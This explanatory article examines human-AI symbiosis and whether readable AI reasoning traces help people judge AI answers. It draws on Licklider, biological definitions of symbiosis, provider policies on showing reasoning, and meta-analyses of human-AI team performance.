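# Human-AI symbiosis and the use of readable AI reasoning in its design

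## What are human-AI symbiosis and readable reasoning?

Human-AI symbiosis is the proposal that a person and an AI system should work as a close pair, each doing what the other does badly, so that the person achieves more than they could alone. In biology, symbiosis is any close and lasting association between different species, including one that harms either party. People who apply the word to computers nearly always mean that the person benefits.

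Readable reasoning is text in which an AI system works through a problem in ordinary language that a person can follow. Leading language models now write such text before answering hard questions.

Anyone who works with a capable but fallible partner has to decide whether to accept each of the partner's answers. A person can ask a human colleague how she reached her view and look for weak points in her reasoning. If an AI system's reasoning were readable in the same way, the person might catch its mistakes and have some justification for accepting its good answers, and the two would then do better work together.

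### Licklider's partnership

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960) took his model from the fig tree and the wasp that pollinates it. The tree needs the wasp to reproduce, and the wasp depends on the tree for food because its larva lives and feeds in the ovary of the fig. Licklider hoped that human brains and computers would become as tightly coupled within "not too many years", but he judged that no such partnership existed yet.

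Licklider distinguished his idea of symbiosis from two arrangements that already existed. In the first, a machine extends a person's arm or eye and the person supplies all the initiative, so there is only one organism and its equipment. In the second, engineers try to automate a whole system, fall short, and leave human operators to do whatever the machine cannot. Licklider called these systems "semi-automatic" and did not count them as symbiotic, because the people in them were there more to help the machine than to be helped by it.

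His case for something better rested partly on a log he tried to keep of his working hours in the spring and summer of 1957. He found that he spent about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think. He spent hours plotting graphs, and more hours teaching an assistant to plot them, but saw the relations as soon as the graphs were finished. Once, he wanted to compare six experiments on how well listeners understand speech against background noise. No two experimenters had defined the speech-to-noise ratio the same way, so he calculated for several hours to make the figures comparable and then needed only a few seconds to learn what he wanted to know. He also noticed, with some embarrassment, that he chose problems largely by whether the clerical work was feasible.

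This is thin evidence. Licklider was the only subject, he gave no breakdown of the hours behind the figure, and he admitted that the sampling was inadequate. But the record makes his argument easy to follow. If most intellectual work is preparation, and machines do it faster and more accurately than people, then handing it to a machine would free most of the day for the part that needs a person.

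In Licklider's division of labour, people would set the goals, form the hypotheses, choose the criteria and judge the results. They would also handle the very improbable situations that no programmer had foreseen, which he thought were too numerous to neglect. Computers would turn hypotheses into models and test them against data, run simulations, plot graphs, and carry out the routine operations that fill the time between decisions. They would also do some diagnosis and pattern-matching, but in a clearly secondary role.

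Licklider wanted computers to help people formulate problems as well as save labour. Computers in 1960 solved problems that someone had already formulated in full, but many problems are hard to formulate in advance. He imagined a person working by trial and error while the computer cooperated by "turning up flaws in the reasoning". He also wanted the exchange to be fast. To show the delay he wanted to avoid, he described a commander who formulates a problem today, spends tomorrow with a programmer, and receives a 20-foot sheet of numbers the following week, when the battle is already over. So he asked for a display surface on which a person and a computer could write notes and equations to each other, as two engineers do at a blackboard.

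Licklider expected the partnership to be temporary. He thought it entirely possible that machines would eventually outdo the human brain in most of its functions, and he conceded the distant future to them. Before then, he expected "a fairly long interim" in which people and computers would make the main intellectual advances together. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines alone would not do much thinking of military significance before 1980. Based on that estimate, Licklider allowed five years to develop the symbiosis and 15 years to use it, then added that the 15 might be 10 or 500. This uncertainty matters for any modern version of the proposal, because such a partnership is worth building only while the person still contributes something that the machine lacks.

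Two years later, the engineer Douglas Engelbart, at the Stanford Research Institute, set out a related programme in *Augmenting Human Intellect*, a report for the Air Force (Engelbart, 1962). He treated a person and the tools, concepts and methods that person uses as a single system. A shorter version, *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect* (Engelbart, 1963), defined augmentation as an increase in someone's capability to approach a complex problem, understand it well enough for their needs, and derive solutions. Engelbart thus measured success by the person's own comprehension, so a pair that produced better answers while its human member understood less would do poorly.

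Licklider observed that people give computers steps to follow, but give each other goals and leave the steps to the other person. He thought that the difference between human and computer languages might be the most serious obstacle to true symbiosis. That obstacle has largely gone, because anyone can now give a language model a goal in plain English. But the user no longer knows what steps the computer follows. A programmer in 1960 who doubted a result could check the instructions a person had written, whereas someone who doubts a language model's answer has to look for the steps elsewhere, which is why readable reasoning matters.

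### How a reasoning model produces its answer

A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Each new token depends on all the text before it, including what the model has just generated. If a model must answer immediately, it has to do all the necessary calculation within the few tokens of the answer. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out its working before it answers. This working becomes part of the model's input, so the model can use an intermediate result from one line in the next.

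This text is the reasoning trace, which many researchers call the chain of thought. *Thinking*, Anthropic's guide for developers who build on its Claude models, describes a typical trace, in which the model restates the question, tries approaches, checks intermediate results and abandons paths that fail. OpenAI says traces range from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens. Four tokens are roughly three words, so traces at the upper end are about as long as a novella.

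Mechanically, a model's reasoning trace is the same kind of output as its answer. The blog post *What Is Reasoning* (2026) explains that OpenAI's gpt-oss models learn during training to emit a marker that opens a separate channel for scratch work. The software around the model can then separate the trace from the answer, and the company that runs it can decide who sees each.

People who ask an AI system for its reasoning may therefore receive any of three texts. Suppose a teacher planning a trip for 28 pupils can hire a 30-seat coach for £240 or a 50-seat coach for £330. She asks a model which to take, and it recommends the 30-seat coach. The texts below are invented.

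| Form | Who writes it, and when | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning trace | The model, before it answers | "28 pupils, 30 seats, fits. £240 against £330. Wait, adults. One per ten pupils would be 3, so 31 people. One too many. But the question only mentions pupils. Maybe the staff drive separately. Assume that. Small coach." |
| Reasoning summary | A second model, working from the trace | "I compared the size of the group with the seats on each coach, considered whether adults would travel, and weighed the difference in price." |
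| Post-hoc explanation | The model, after the answer, when the teacher asks why | "The smaller coach has enough seats for your 28 pupils and costs £90 less." |

The teacher knows that three colleagues are coming on the coach. If she reads the trace, she finds the assumption that the staff will drive separately, and she can correct it in one sentence. The summary shows that the question of adults came up, but it leaves out the count of 31 and the assumption used to dismiss it. The post-hoc explanation, a justification written after the answer is fixed, contains only true statements and gives her no reason for doubt.

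In real examples, the summarized reasoning and the answer can differ. In one from Anthropic, a developer asks for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. The summarized thinking contains three lines of division and reaches 21. The model then begins its answer by saying it will use Euclid's algorithm, as though it had not yet done the work. The explanation agrees with the earlier working, so the reader loses nothing. *Reasoning models*, an earlier edition of OpenAI's developer guide, uses a question about the capital of France. The summary includes a thought about adding a hint of the charm of Paris, but the six-word answer leaves it out.

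Even the trace is only text that the model generated while producing its answer, and it may not reflect what determined that answer. Researchers call a trace faithful if it does.

### What the providers show in late 2026

The teacher would probably not see the trace, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all withhold it from customers of their hosted models and offer a summary instead.

Anthropic states that no display setting returns the raw chain of thought. A developer can ask for a summary, which a different model writes. The summary is off by default on the company's newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, but was on by default on Claude Opus 4.6 and earlier models. With several of the newer models, a user who asks for the internal reasoning in the answer may get a refusal.

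OpenAI likewise tells developers, in the November 2026 edition of its guide, that its API does not return the text of the reasoning. In the June 2026 edition, it offered a summary on request and warned that some organisations might have to verify their identity first. Google provides only what it calls thought summaries for its Gemini models, and developers have to enable them.

Developers who keep the default settings on these companies' current models therefore pass on answers without any reasoning. The model has usually still written a trace, and the customer pays for all its tokens. These rules apply to developers, and the companies' own applications may show more. OpenAI tells users in *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT*, a help page from mid-2026, that they can add instructions while the model is still thinking, which at least lets them correct it partway through.

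The companies have given brief reasons for using summaries. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, a guide from the period of its o3 and o4-mini models, attributes the practice to safety. Anthropic writes of preventing misuse. Its *Preserved thinking*, a notice about a related restriction on how developers may handle blocks of reasoning, identifies the misuse that restriction targets as distillation, in which someone trains a rival model on the output of an existing one. Preventing distillation is at least partly a commercial motive, and it is unrelated to whether a trace would help the person who asked the question.

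Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are the exception, because whoever runs one can see the whole trace. OpenAI released gpt-oss as an open-weight model, but its *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* advises developers against showing the raw text to end users.

The few people who read raw traces are therefore mainly the providers' own staff and people who run open-weight models. The general public reads summaries and post-hoc explanations. An experiment in which people read full traces does not directly show how well they would do with commercial products, and a finding about traces as evidence of what a model is doing may not apply to summaries of those traces.

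### The hypothesis

Google recommends that developers who get an unexpected response from Gemini study the thought summary, see how the model broke down the task and reached its conclusion, and use that to steer it towards the right result. The advice is sensible, but it concerns people who already suspect that something is wrong. Advocates of readable reasoning as a basis for symbiosis need a stronger claim, which runs in three steps:

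1. Readable reasoning lets a person see when the AI errs, including when the answer alone looks fine.
2. Because the person can tell good answers from bad ones, his or her trust becomes calibrated: high where the AI is reliable and low where it is not.
3. Because the person accepts the good answers and corrects or rejects the bad ones, the pair does better than either member would alone.

Reading the trace helped the teacher with the coach because it took only a few seconds, the trace stated the faulty assumption plainly, and she happened to know the fact that exposed it. It would not have helped if any of these conditions had been missing. If the model had chosen the small coach for a reason absent from the trace, she could have read every line without finding the error. A fluent argument for the wrong coach might have raised her confidence in it, making her trust less accurate than before.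 Even calibrated trust doesn't guarantee a better result. Someone who rightly doubts an answer but has no better one avoids a mistake without solving the problem. And if the AI is almost always right, reading its traces may take more time than catching its errors is worth.

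## When does a human-AI system count as symbiotic?

### What biologists mean by the word

The broad biological sense of symbiosis, unlike organisms living together, goes back to the German mycologist Anton de Bary in the late 1870s. Tamarit and Andersson (2020), in *Rethinking microbial symbioses*, note that his examples ranged from lichens to organisms that cause disease in plants and animals. Some later biologists wanted to reserve the word for associations that help both partners. The dispute lasted about 130 years, according to *Structural plasticity in root-fungal symbioses*, and current textbooks use the broad sense.

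Biologists sort symbioses by what each partner gains or loses. In mutualism, both gain. In commensalism, one gains and the other is unaffected. In parasitism, one gains at the other's expense. The usual measure of gain and loss, as *A new lexicon in the age of microbiome research* explains, is genetic fitness, roughly an organism's success in leaving offspring.

The same partners can move from one kind of association to another. *A realism-based approach to an ontological representation of symbiotic interactions* gives the example of the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus*, which can live on a person harmlessly and later cause an infection. *A Developing Symbiosis* notes that the effects of an association also come in degrees and change with the environment. Likewise, a chatbot may help one user and harm another, or help someone for a month and harm them over a year.

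Dependence is separate from benefit. An association is obligate for an organism that cannot survive without its partner, and facultative for one that can. Licklider's fig and wasp need each other, but mutualism can also be facultative, since a honeybee that pollinates an apple tree can feed on other flowers. Parasitism can be obligate, since a tapeworm cannot live without a host. *Advances in Marine Microbial Symbionts in the China Sea* is therefore too sweeping when it equates mutualism with obligate dependence and calls parasitism facultative. So a person's need for an AI system is not evidence that the system does them good.

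### Four tests and four cases

These distinctions give four tests for a person and an AI system:

- Close coupling: each party's next step regularly depends on what the other has just done, and the exchange continues over weeks or months.
- Dependence: the person would have to give up or reorganise the activity without the AI, or the AI could not do its part without the person.
- Adaptation on both sides: the person changes in response to this AI, and the AI changes in response to this person.
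- Benefit: at least one party does better than it would alone, and the effect on each decides whether the association is mutualistic, commensal or parasitic.

De Bary's definition requires only a lasting association, which the coupling test covers. People who propose human-AI symbiosis usually want the system to pass the other three tests as well.

One check for dependence is whether the user has to reorganise any standing mental routines when the AI's output is taken away, a criterion Shi (2026) offers in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*. Adaptation is harder to identify. *AGI imagined* describes a loop in which people change their behaviour and preferences after dealing with AI, and AI systems change in response to usage data and feedback. But much of that loop operates across whole populations. When a developer retrains a model on feedback from millions of people,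 the model hardly adapts to any one of them.

The table applies the tests to four familiar systems. The entries are judgements about typical use, not measurements.

| System | Coupling | Dependence | Adaptation | Benefit to the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator | Short exchanges, one sum at a time | Low for anyone who can do the sum on paper | The person may change; the calculator does not | Faster and more accurate sums |
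| Chess engine used for training | Close in practice, absent in tournament play | Low | The player learns; the engine stays the same | Stronger play without the engine |
| Coding agent | Close, over a project that may last months | High if it wrote code that the programmer has not studied | The programmer changes how she works; the agent may keep notes on the project | More software, or faster, if it works |
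| Companion chatbot | Close, often daily | Potentially high | The user forms habits and attachments; the chatbot may store personal details | Comfort now; the longer-term effect is uncertain |

The calculator is only a useful tool, and the chess engine also falls short of symbiosis. The engine may still help the player more than a closer partner would, because she is practising for games in which she will have no help. A coding agent comes closest to what Licklider described. The programmer sets a goal, the agent writes code and runs the tests, and the programmer may learn from a failed test that she formulated the problem badly.

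The companion chatbot does well on coupling, dependence and adaptation, but benefit is the hardest of the four to establish. Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026) warn in *AI as Part of Self*, a position paper on AI and human cognition, that systems which optimise for comfort and low effort may inhibit cognitive and social growth. If they are right, the same process that couples a companion more tightly to its user could also harm them. Designers therefore can't assume that a closer companion will benefit its user.

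Shi ranks integration on five levels, from instrumental use, such as using a calculator, to a state in which a person and an AI jointly maintain and revise the same representations of events. A coding agent whose later behaviour depends on shared project records could reach the fourth level, which Shi calls partial informational integration. Shi considers the top level "not established" for any current system. On this account, even a navigation system that its user cannot do without may remain an external support.

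### Can an AI benefit?

Fitness cannot directly measure whether a language model benefits, because current models do not reproduce in the biological sense. Their developers retrain them or replace them with successors. "Mutual" in "mutual benefit" must therefore mean something else, and it has at least three possible meanings.

One is the developer's gain in money and perhaps data. This gain is real, but it turns human-AI mutualism into ordinary trade between a customer and a company, with the AI as the product. It also separates the two parties' interests, since the company still earns revenue from a subscription the customer no longer needs.

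Continued use is a closer analogue of fitness. Developers keep running the models that people use and carry popular features over into later versions, so features that bring users back spread much as heritable traits do. This happens whether the features solve users' problems or make it hard to leave, so an AI could "benefit" in this sense while its user loses.

The remaining candidate is that the AI gains nothing. A calculator does not benefit from being used, and a language model may not either. The relationship could then be commensalism at best, with only the person benefiting. This would change if an AI system had experiences that could go well or badly for it, but the other two candidates do not depend on whether any system does.

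Writers on symbiotic AI often avoid the question of who benefits by speaking of mutual improvement. *Building Symbiotic Artificial Intelligence* (Calvano, Curci and colleagues, 2025) calls for people and AI to augment each other and learn from each other over time. An AI system can perform better after a person corrects it, but this benefits whoever wants the better performance. "Mutual" here therefore means that both sides adapt, and it leaves open who gains. The person's gain is the one that matters for the hypothesis about readable reasoning.

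### Partner or tool

Licklider wanted people to think with a computer as they would with a colleague whose competence supplements their own. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (Tong, 2026) traces two traditions from the early 1960s. Those who follow Licklider build teammates that adapt to their users, who adapt to them in turn, while those who follow Engelbart build tools that enlarge what a person can do. Tong also finds that many writers use "augmented" and "symbiotic" intelligence interchangeably, while others distinguish them. Licklider left goals and judgement to people, so Tong overstates the partnership by calling it "co-equal".

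The case for the partner view is that difficult work needs more than commands. Members of a good team know what the task is, how the equipment behaves, what each of them does well and who is responsible for which part. Psychologists call this overlap in knowledge a shared mental model. Tong argues that an AI's explanations help build one with its user, which then lets the two coordinate. In the school trip example, the trace would have shown the teacher that the AI was seating only the pupils, which was not the task she had in mind. However, the research Tong cites to link shared mental models to performance is largely on teams of people, and it does not establish that an AI's explanations have the same effect.

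Ben Shneiderman, an American computer scientist who works on human-centred AI, objects to the metaphor itself. According to Tong, he argues that talk of autonomous teammates blurs responsibility and leads designers to imitate human social behaviour when they should be giving people control. An AI system can't answer for a mistake as a colleague can. Shi is more sympathetic to close integration, but also holds that accountability should stay with people and institutions unless independent evidence shows that an AI has the relevant kinds of control and competence.

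Shneiderman prefers what he calls a supertool, a system with both high automation and high human control. Designers have often assumed that more automation means less control, but he treats the two as independent. The standard example is a digital camera, which measures the light and steadies the image automatically while the photographer decides what picture to take. On this view, a coding agent could do a great deal by itself and still be a tool, provided the programmer can direct it, stop it and undo its work.

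That proviso matters most. A photographer can see at once whether a picture is good, so her control over the camera is informed. A programmer who can undo changes but cannot tell whether 2,000 new lines of code are correct has much weaker control. Gutoreva and colleagues raise a related objection. AI systems increasingly direct people's attention and frame their choices before they consciously deliberate, and people can hardly govern a tool by their own judgement if the tool has already shaped that judgement. Shneiderman's framework is still right about who should answer for the result. But high control requires that people understand what they are controlling, and the framework needs some way to give them that understanding, for which readable reasoning is one candidate.

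### Part of the person's mind

The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in *The Extended Mind* (1998) that thinking can take place partly outside the head. Suppose someone keeps every appointment in a notebook, always carries it, and relies on it as readily as other people rely on memory. On Clark and Chalmers's view, the notebook is part of that person's mind because it functions as memory. Shi gives their main criteria as reliable availability (the person can always get at the information) and automatic endorsement (the person accepts it without a second thought).

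An AI assistant on a phone can meet the availability criterion, but automatic endorsement is a problem for the account. The owner of the notebook has reason to accept its entries because she wrote them herself, whereas a language model produces new claims, some of them false. A user who checks the model's answers doesn't meet the endorsement criterion, and a user who accepts them automatically is over-reliant whenever the model is wrong. By this criterion, the AI becomes more fully part of someone's mind as that person stops examining it, but readable reasoning is supposed to help people examine it.

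Gutoreva and colleagues try to keep the idea of the extended mind without the blind acceptance. In their version, which they call symbiotic cognition, a person and an AI form one unit for acquiring knowledge, and each constrains the other. The person remains responsible for goals, values and interpretation, while the AI searches for patterns, integrates information and explores alternatives. They argue that controlling the AI from outside will not be enough, and that safety should come from the design of the whole unit, an approach they call cognitive co-regulation. They fear unstructured delegation, in which people hand over evaluation along with the labour and lose the ability to evaluate. They recommend explicit boundaries, such as requiring the AI to justify its claims, signal uncertainty and draw on diverse sources.

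These are sensible design aims, but they do not require the premise that the AI is part of the self. A programmer can demand justifications from a system that she regards as separate from her. The premise may even make checking harder, because it is easier to check something you see as separate from yourself. The company that owns a hosted model can also alter it overnight or withdraw it, and it would be odd for an outsider to have that power over part of someone's mind. Gutoreva and colleagues offer a position and propose some measurements, but they run no experiment to test whether people who treat AI as part of themselves think better or worse.

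Shi asks for more demanding evidence of integration, and frequent use alone would not count. A person's recollections would have to change the AI's record, and what the AI retrieves would have to change what that person later remembers or infers. The shared material would then have to carry over into planning and other tasks. Researchers could look for these effects in long-term studies.

### A new evolutionary individual

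The evolutionary biologists Rainey and Hochberg (2025) take the biological metaphor literally. In *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, they argue that growing interdependence could turn humans and AI into a single unit on which natural selection acts. Similar transitions have happened before, when single cells gave rise to many-celled organisms and when two free-living microbes merged to form the complex cell from which animals and plants descend.

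Selection can act on human-AI pairs only if the pairs vary, reproduce as pairs, and pass on to their offspring pairs the features that made them succeed or fail. In an earlier paper, *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, Rainey (2023) argued that an outside structure, which he calls a scaffold, can impose these conditions on parties that have no tendency to combine.

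A laboratory experiment in that paper shows the mechanism. Researchers filled 60 small wells with mixtures of two bacterial strains that differed only in colour, one red and one green. Every 48 hours they discarded half the wells and used samples from each of the others to start two new ones. When they kept wells at random, the faster-growing green strain had taken over every well after 35 rounds. When they kept the wells closest to an even mixture, both strains survived. The experimenters' rule made each mixture behave as a unit that could leave descendants, even though the bacteria had not evolved to cooperate beforehand.

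For humans, the scaffold would be social. Rainey imagines a society that requires everyone to carry an AI device and copies the algorithms from parents' devices to their children's. Children would then inherit genes and algorithms together, and selection could favour combinations that left more descendants.

In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, Rainey (2026) argues that people and present AI systems do not yet form a new kind of individual. Today's language models persist and improve through retraining, but they do not reproduce, and no human-AI pair has offspring. These models can alter the conditions under which people evolve, but a new individual would require AI lineages that replicate and become bound to human ones, or AI that parents reliably pass on to children. Rainey also considers a firm whose routines and decisions are encoded in portable AI. Its owners could copy the system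 into new settings and recruit new staff around it, and competition might then favour the combinations of staff and AI that replicated best.

The strongest objection is that interdependence is not enough. *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution* explains that in a true transition, the parts lose the capacity to reproduce on their own. A liver cell cannot leave the body and reproduce independently, but people can have children without AI. heise online's *Are humans and AI merging to form an "evolutionary individual"?* reports that Rainey and Hochberg point to AI's influence on how people choose partners. That influence could affect who has children with whom, but the children would still not inherit a human-AI pair. Millions of people also use the same few models, so the pairs differ mainly in their people and stored histories, and selection has little variation to act on among the AIs.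 Schönfeldt, in *A Major Evolutionary Transition in Individuality through Replicating Augmented Collective Intelligence Organisations*, likewise finds it unclear how humans and replicating AI lineages could become subject to such a process.

Rainey calls the human-AI analysis speculative, and the Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026) says the paper does not predict the transition. The paper is most useful on who benefits from a merger. When two microbes merged into the complex cell, one gave rise to the nucleus and the other became the mitochondrion, which lost most of its genes and now supplies energy under the nucleus's control. Evolutionary theory does not guarantee that the party that starts such a merger will end up in charge. A human-AI individual might flourish as a whole while its human members had less say over their lives than people do now.

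### A test for parasitism

Hu-Bolz and Stovold (2025), in *Can We Tell if ChatGPT is a Parasite?*, built a simulation to study this kind of question. They start from a plausible feedback loop. Asking a chatbot takes less effort than finding something out from one's surroundings, but the more a person asks, the less practised they become at finding things out themselves, which makes asking more attractive. Meanwhile, the chatbot learns about the person and, through the person, about the world.

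Hu-Bolz and Stovold's model has three parties: a user, an AI and the user's environment. At any moment, the user knows the task well or poorly, the AI is strong or weak, and the environment is complex or simple. Adjustable weights determine how strongly each party's current state affects the next state of the others, and the simulated user learns by trial and error which prompts work. Hu-Bolz and Stovold averaged their results over 50 runs of each set-up.

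They measured the coupling between user and AI with mutual information, which is the amount that knowing one party's state reduces uncertainty about the other's. In its simplest form it is

I(S; M) = Σ p(s, m) log [ p(s, m) / (p(s) p(m)) ]

where p(s, m) is the probability of finding the user in state s and the AI in state m at the same time, and the sum covers all combinations of states. If the two vary independently, p(s, m) equals p(s) p(m), every logarithm is zero, and so is the total. Mutual information has no direction, so they also used transfer entropy, which measures how far one party's past helps to predict the other's next state beyond what the other's own past already shows.

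When the AI influenced the user strongly but changed slowly itself, mutual information stayed high and the pair's behaviour became more predictable. Hu-Bolz and Stovold take this as a sign that the two were acting as one unit. In another set-up, they made the user almost insensitive to the AI and let the AI's state depend heavily on its own past. Mutual information rose briefly and then fell, and transfer entropy showed that the user influenced the AI but the AI had very little influence on the user. They call this parasitic behaviour.

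The one-way flow of information in that run is not parasitism by the biological definition, because parasitism requires a loss and the researchers report none for the user. A one-way flow with no loss to the user would be commensalism. Information also differs from the food a tapeworm takes, since someone who tells a chatbot about their work still knows about it. The imbalance is also partly built in, because the researchers set the AI's influence on the user close to zero. Their measure of the user's information, entropy, does not measure the user's welfare. Entropy is highest when the user is equally likely to know the task well or poorly, and a user who always knew it well would score zero.

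In Hu-Bolz and Stovold's opening story, the person gradually becomes unable to manage without the machine, and that loss would justify the word. To detect it, researchers would have to measure what people can do alone before and after they start using the AI. For now, the answer to the question in Hu-Bolz and Stovold's title is no. They acknowledge that they have not calibrated the model with real data, and they plan user studies to do so.

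Gutoreva and colleagues also propose measuring symbiotic coupling by the mutual information between a person's decisions and an AI's over repeated interactions. This would give a high score to someone who copied every suggestion. Another measure they propose is how far the person's conclusions diverge from the AI's suggestions. It would detect the copying but give a high score to someone who rejected sound advice. Researchers can't tell from either measure whether the person benefited unless they also know which decisions were right.

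### Principles from the AI Act

Calvano and colleagues approached the problem as designers. They wanted principles for building "symbiotic AI" that would also comply with the AI Act, the European Union's law that regulates AI systems according to their risk. They searched a database of academic papers from 2022 to 2024 and retained 58 of the 762 results. From these they drew four principles:

| Principle | What it covers |
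|---|---|
| Transparency | Explanations of why the system produced an output, in a form people can interpret |
| Fairness | Accurate information and no unjustified discrimination |
| Automation level | People can supervise the system or take part in its decisions, as the situation requires |
| Protection | Privacy, safety and security |

They add three broader properties: trustworthiness, robustness and sustainability. They say the properties are "not a sufficient condition" for a system to be symbiotic.

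The four principles describe a decent AI system of any kind, probably because they come overwhelmingly from work about the law. The query that combined "symbiotic AI" with the AI Act returned only one paper. A program that screens loan applications could be transparent, fair, well supervised and secure without having a lasting relationship with anyone. None of the principles requires the system to adapt to a particular person, or the person to do better with it than without it. Transparency does connect with readable reasoning, since Calvano and colleagues hold that people can supervise a system only if they understand its outputs. But they also found that most of the literature discusses this only in general terms and offers no technical designs for achieving it.

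Antonio Curci, a member of the same group, is now trying to turn the principles into something designers can use. *Designing Symbiotic AI through a Multidisciplinary Framework* describes three case studies. In one, language models helped plan a usability study, but only in very limited ways, such as brainstorming. Another produced a model that classifies brain scans as ill or healthy with 90 per cent accuracy. The third uses language models to describe the findings of an Alzheimer's detection system, and physicians are checking the descriptions. Physicians cannot yet correct the brain-scan model's behaviour, which is how the system would adapt to its users. That feature and the final validation of the framework are left for future work.

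## Do people and AI decide better together than apart?

A person and an AI achieve complementarity when together they outperform the better of the two working alone. This is a stricter standard than the person improving with the AI's help. Suppose a doctor working alone reads 70 per cent of scans correctly, an AI system alone reads 90 per cent correctly, and the doctor reads 85 per cent correctly with the AI's help. The doctor has improved by 15 percentage points, but the hospital would get five more scans right in every hundred if it let the AI read them alone. To achieve complementarity, the pair would have to beat 90 per cent.

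The right comparison depends on the choices available. If the law requires a doctor to sign every report, the hospital can't use the AI alone, so the relevant comparison is between the doctor with the AI and the doctor without it. If the AI could do the job alone, a pair that performs worse than the AI takes up the doctor's time and makes more mistakes. The hypothesis about readable reasoning is held to the stricter standard, that the pair does better than either the person or the AI alone. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) defines complementarity for a particular task, set of cases and procedure for exchanging information, so a pair may achieve it under one procedure but not another.

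### When a reviewer improves on the AI

In the simplest arrangement, an AI answers a series of two-option questions and a person reviews each answer. Rejecting an answer means choosing the other option. Let A be the probability that the AI is right. The person rejects a share r of the AI's wrong answers (right overrides) and a share f of its right answers (wrong overrides). The final answer is correct if the AI was right and the person left it alone, or if the AI was wrong and the person overruled it:

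Team accuracy = A(1 − f) + (1 − A)r

The AI alone scores A. Subtracting A leaves (1 − A)r − Af, which is positive only if

r / f > A / (1 − A)

The right-hand side is the odds that the AI is correct. If the AI is right nine times for every time it is wrong, the reviewer has to be more than nine times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one.

When the AI is right 90 per cent of the time (A = 0.9), a reviewer who rejects half of the wrong answers and 5 per cent of the right ones has a ratio of 10, and the pair scores 90.5 per cent, half a point better than the AI alone. If she rejects 6 per cent of the right ones instead, the ratio drops to 8.3 and the pair scores 89.6 per cent, slightly worse than the AI alone. Most employers would be happy with her in either case, because she catches half of all errors and seldom rejects a right answer.

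At A = 0.99, the ratio must exceed 99. Such an AI makes ten mistakes in 1,000 answers. A reviewer who corrects five of them leaves accuracy unchanged if she also spoils five of the 990 right answers, and lowers it if she spoils six.

| AI accuracy | r / f must exceed | Highest tolerable f if r is 50% | Most that any reviewer could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.5 | 33% | 40 points |
| 75% | 3 | 17% | 25 points |
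| 90% | 9 | 5.6% | 10 points |
| 99% | 99 | 0.5% | 1 point |

A reviewer who ignores the AI and answers every question from her own judgement is right with probability H, whether or not the AI is right. She therefore rejects a share H of its wrong answers and 1 − H of its right ones, so her ratio is H / (1 − H), which exceeds A / (1 − A) only if H is greater than A. Someone less accurate than the AI can't improve on it by replacing every answer with her own. She has to know which answers to question, perhaps because she has private knowledge that the AI lacks or because she can see a flaw in its reasoning. When the person is more accurate than the AI, the same calculation applies with the roles reversed, so she has to switch to the AI's answer far more readily when her own is wrong than when it is right.

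The formula describes only one way of working together. With more than two options, rejecting a wrong answer doesn't produce the right one, so r should count only the wrong answers that the reviewer replaces with right ones. A discussion may also lead the pair to an answer that neither had proposed. When people and AI write a report or design a poster together, there may be no single answer to accept or reject, and each can contribute different parts. The formula assumes that the person reviews every case, but an organisation could give some cases to the AI and others to people. It also counts all mistakes equally, whereas a hospital might reasonably accept slightly lower accuracy from a doctor who prevents rare fatal errors.

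Chess players were early to face the problem of working with AI that keeps improving. In 1998, Garry Kasparov played a match against Veselin Topalov in which both could consult a chess program, and in 2005 two amateurs using several programs won an open online tournament that also attracted grandmasters. People began to call such human-machine pairs centaurs. Engines have since become much stronger than any human player, and many players now say they can add little to an engine's choice. The early successes are publicly recorded but few. The later decline in what humans add is less firmly documented. The evidence for it is largely engine ratings and players' testimony, which is weaker than trials of the same engine with and without a human partner would be.

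### What the experiments found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of many others. It covers 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. The meta-analysis expresses every result as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the scores, so that accuracy in one study can be compared with quality ratings in another. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

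People with AI did clearly better than people alone, with an average effect of +0.64. Compared with whichever party was better alone, they did worse, at −0.23, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07. The losses and gains varied widely:

| Experiments | Pair against the better party (g) |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Decisions between fixed options | −0.27 |
| Creation of open-ended content | +0.19 |
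| Person better than AI alone | +0.46 |
| AI better than person alone | −0.54 |

The gain on creation tasks rests on only 34 results and could be zero, although the difference between creation and decision tasks is statistically reliable. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people and AI can easily divide creative work because some parts need human insight and others are routine. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then chose between the two answers.

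The largest difference in the table is between cases where people were better alone and cases where the AI was. One experiment included both cases. Participants saw an AI's prediction and then gave their own answer, and the AI was right 73 per cent of the time on each task. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55 per cent alone and 69 per cent with the AI, four points below the AI alone. In classifying pictures of birds, people scored 81 per cent alone and 90 per cent with the AI.

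With A = 0.73, the ratio of right to wrong overrides had to exceed 2.7 in both tasks, and people fell short of that on the hotel reviews. On the bird pictures, the pair gained 17 of the 27 points available, so people must have corrected at least 63 per cent of the AI's mistakes. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust a machine that does it. Both results fit this explanation, but the experiment did not test it separately.

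In more than 95 per cent of the systems studied, the person made the final decision. Whether the AI offered an explanation made no detectable difference. The meta-analysis left out any task that one party could not attempt alone, and some of the most useful partnerships may involve such tasks.

Most of the AI systems in those experiments were older classifiers, and a language model that can discuss its answers might do better. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), by the same three researchers, covers generative AI. It uses AI agents to find papers, extract the figures and update the result as new studies appear. By 26 October 2026 it had covered 420 peer-reviewed papers, almost none of which had been in the earlier analysis. On average, people and AI together did better than people alone (an effect of +0.53) but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI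 (−0.35).

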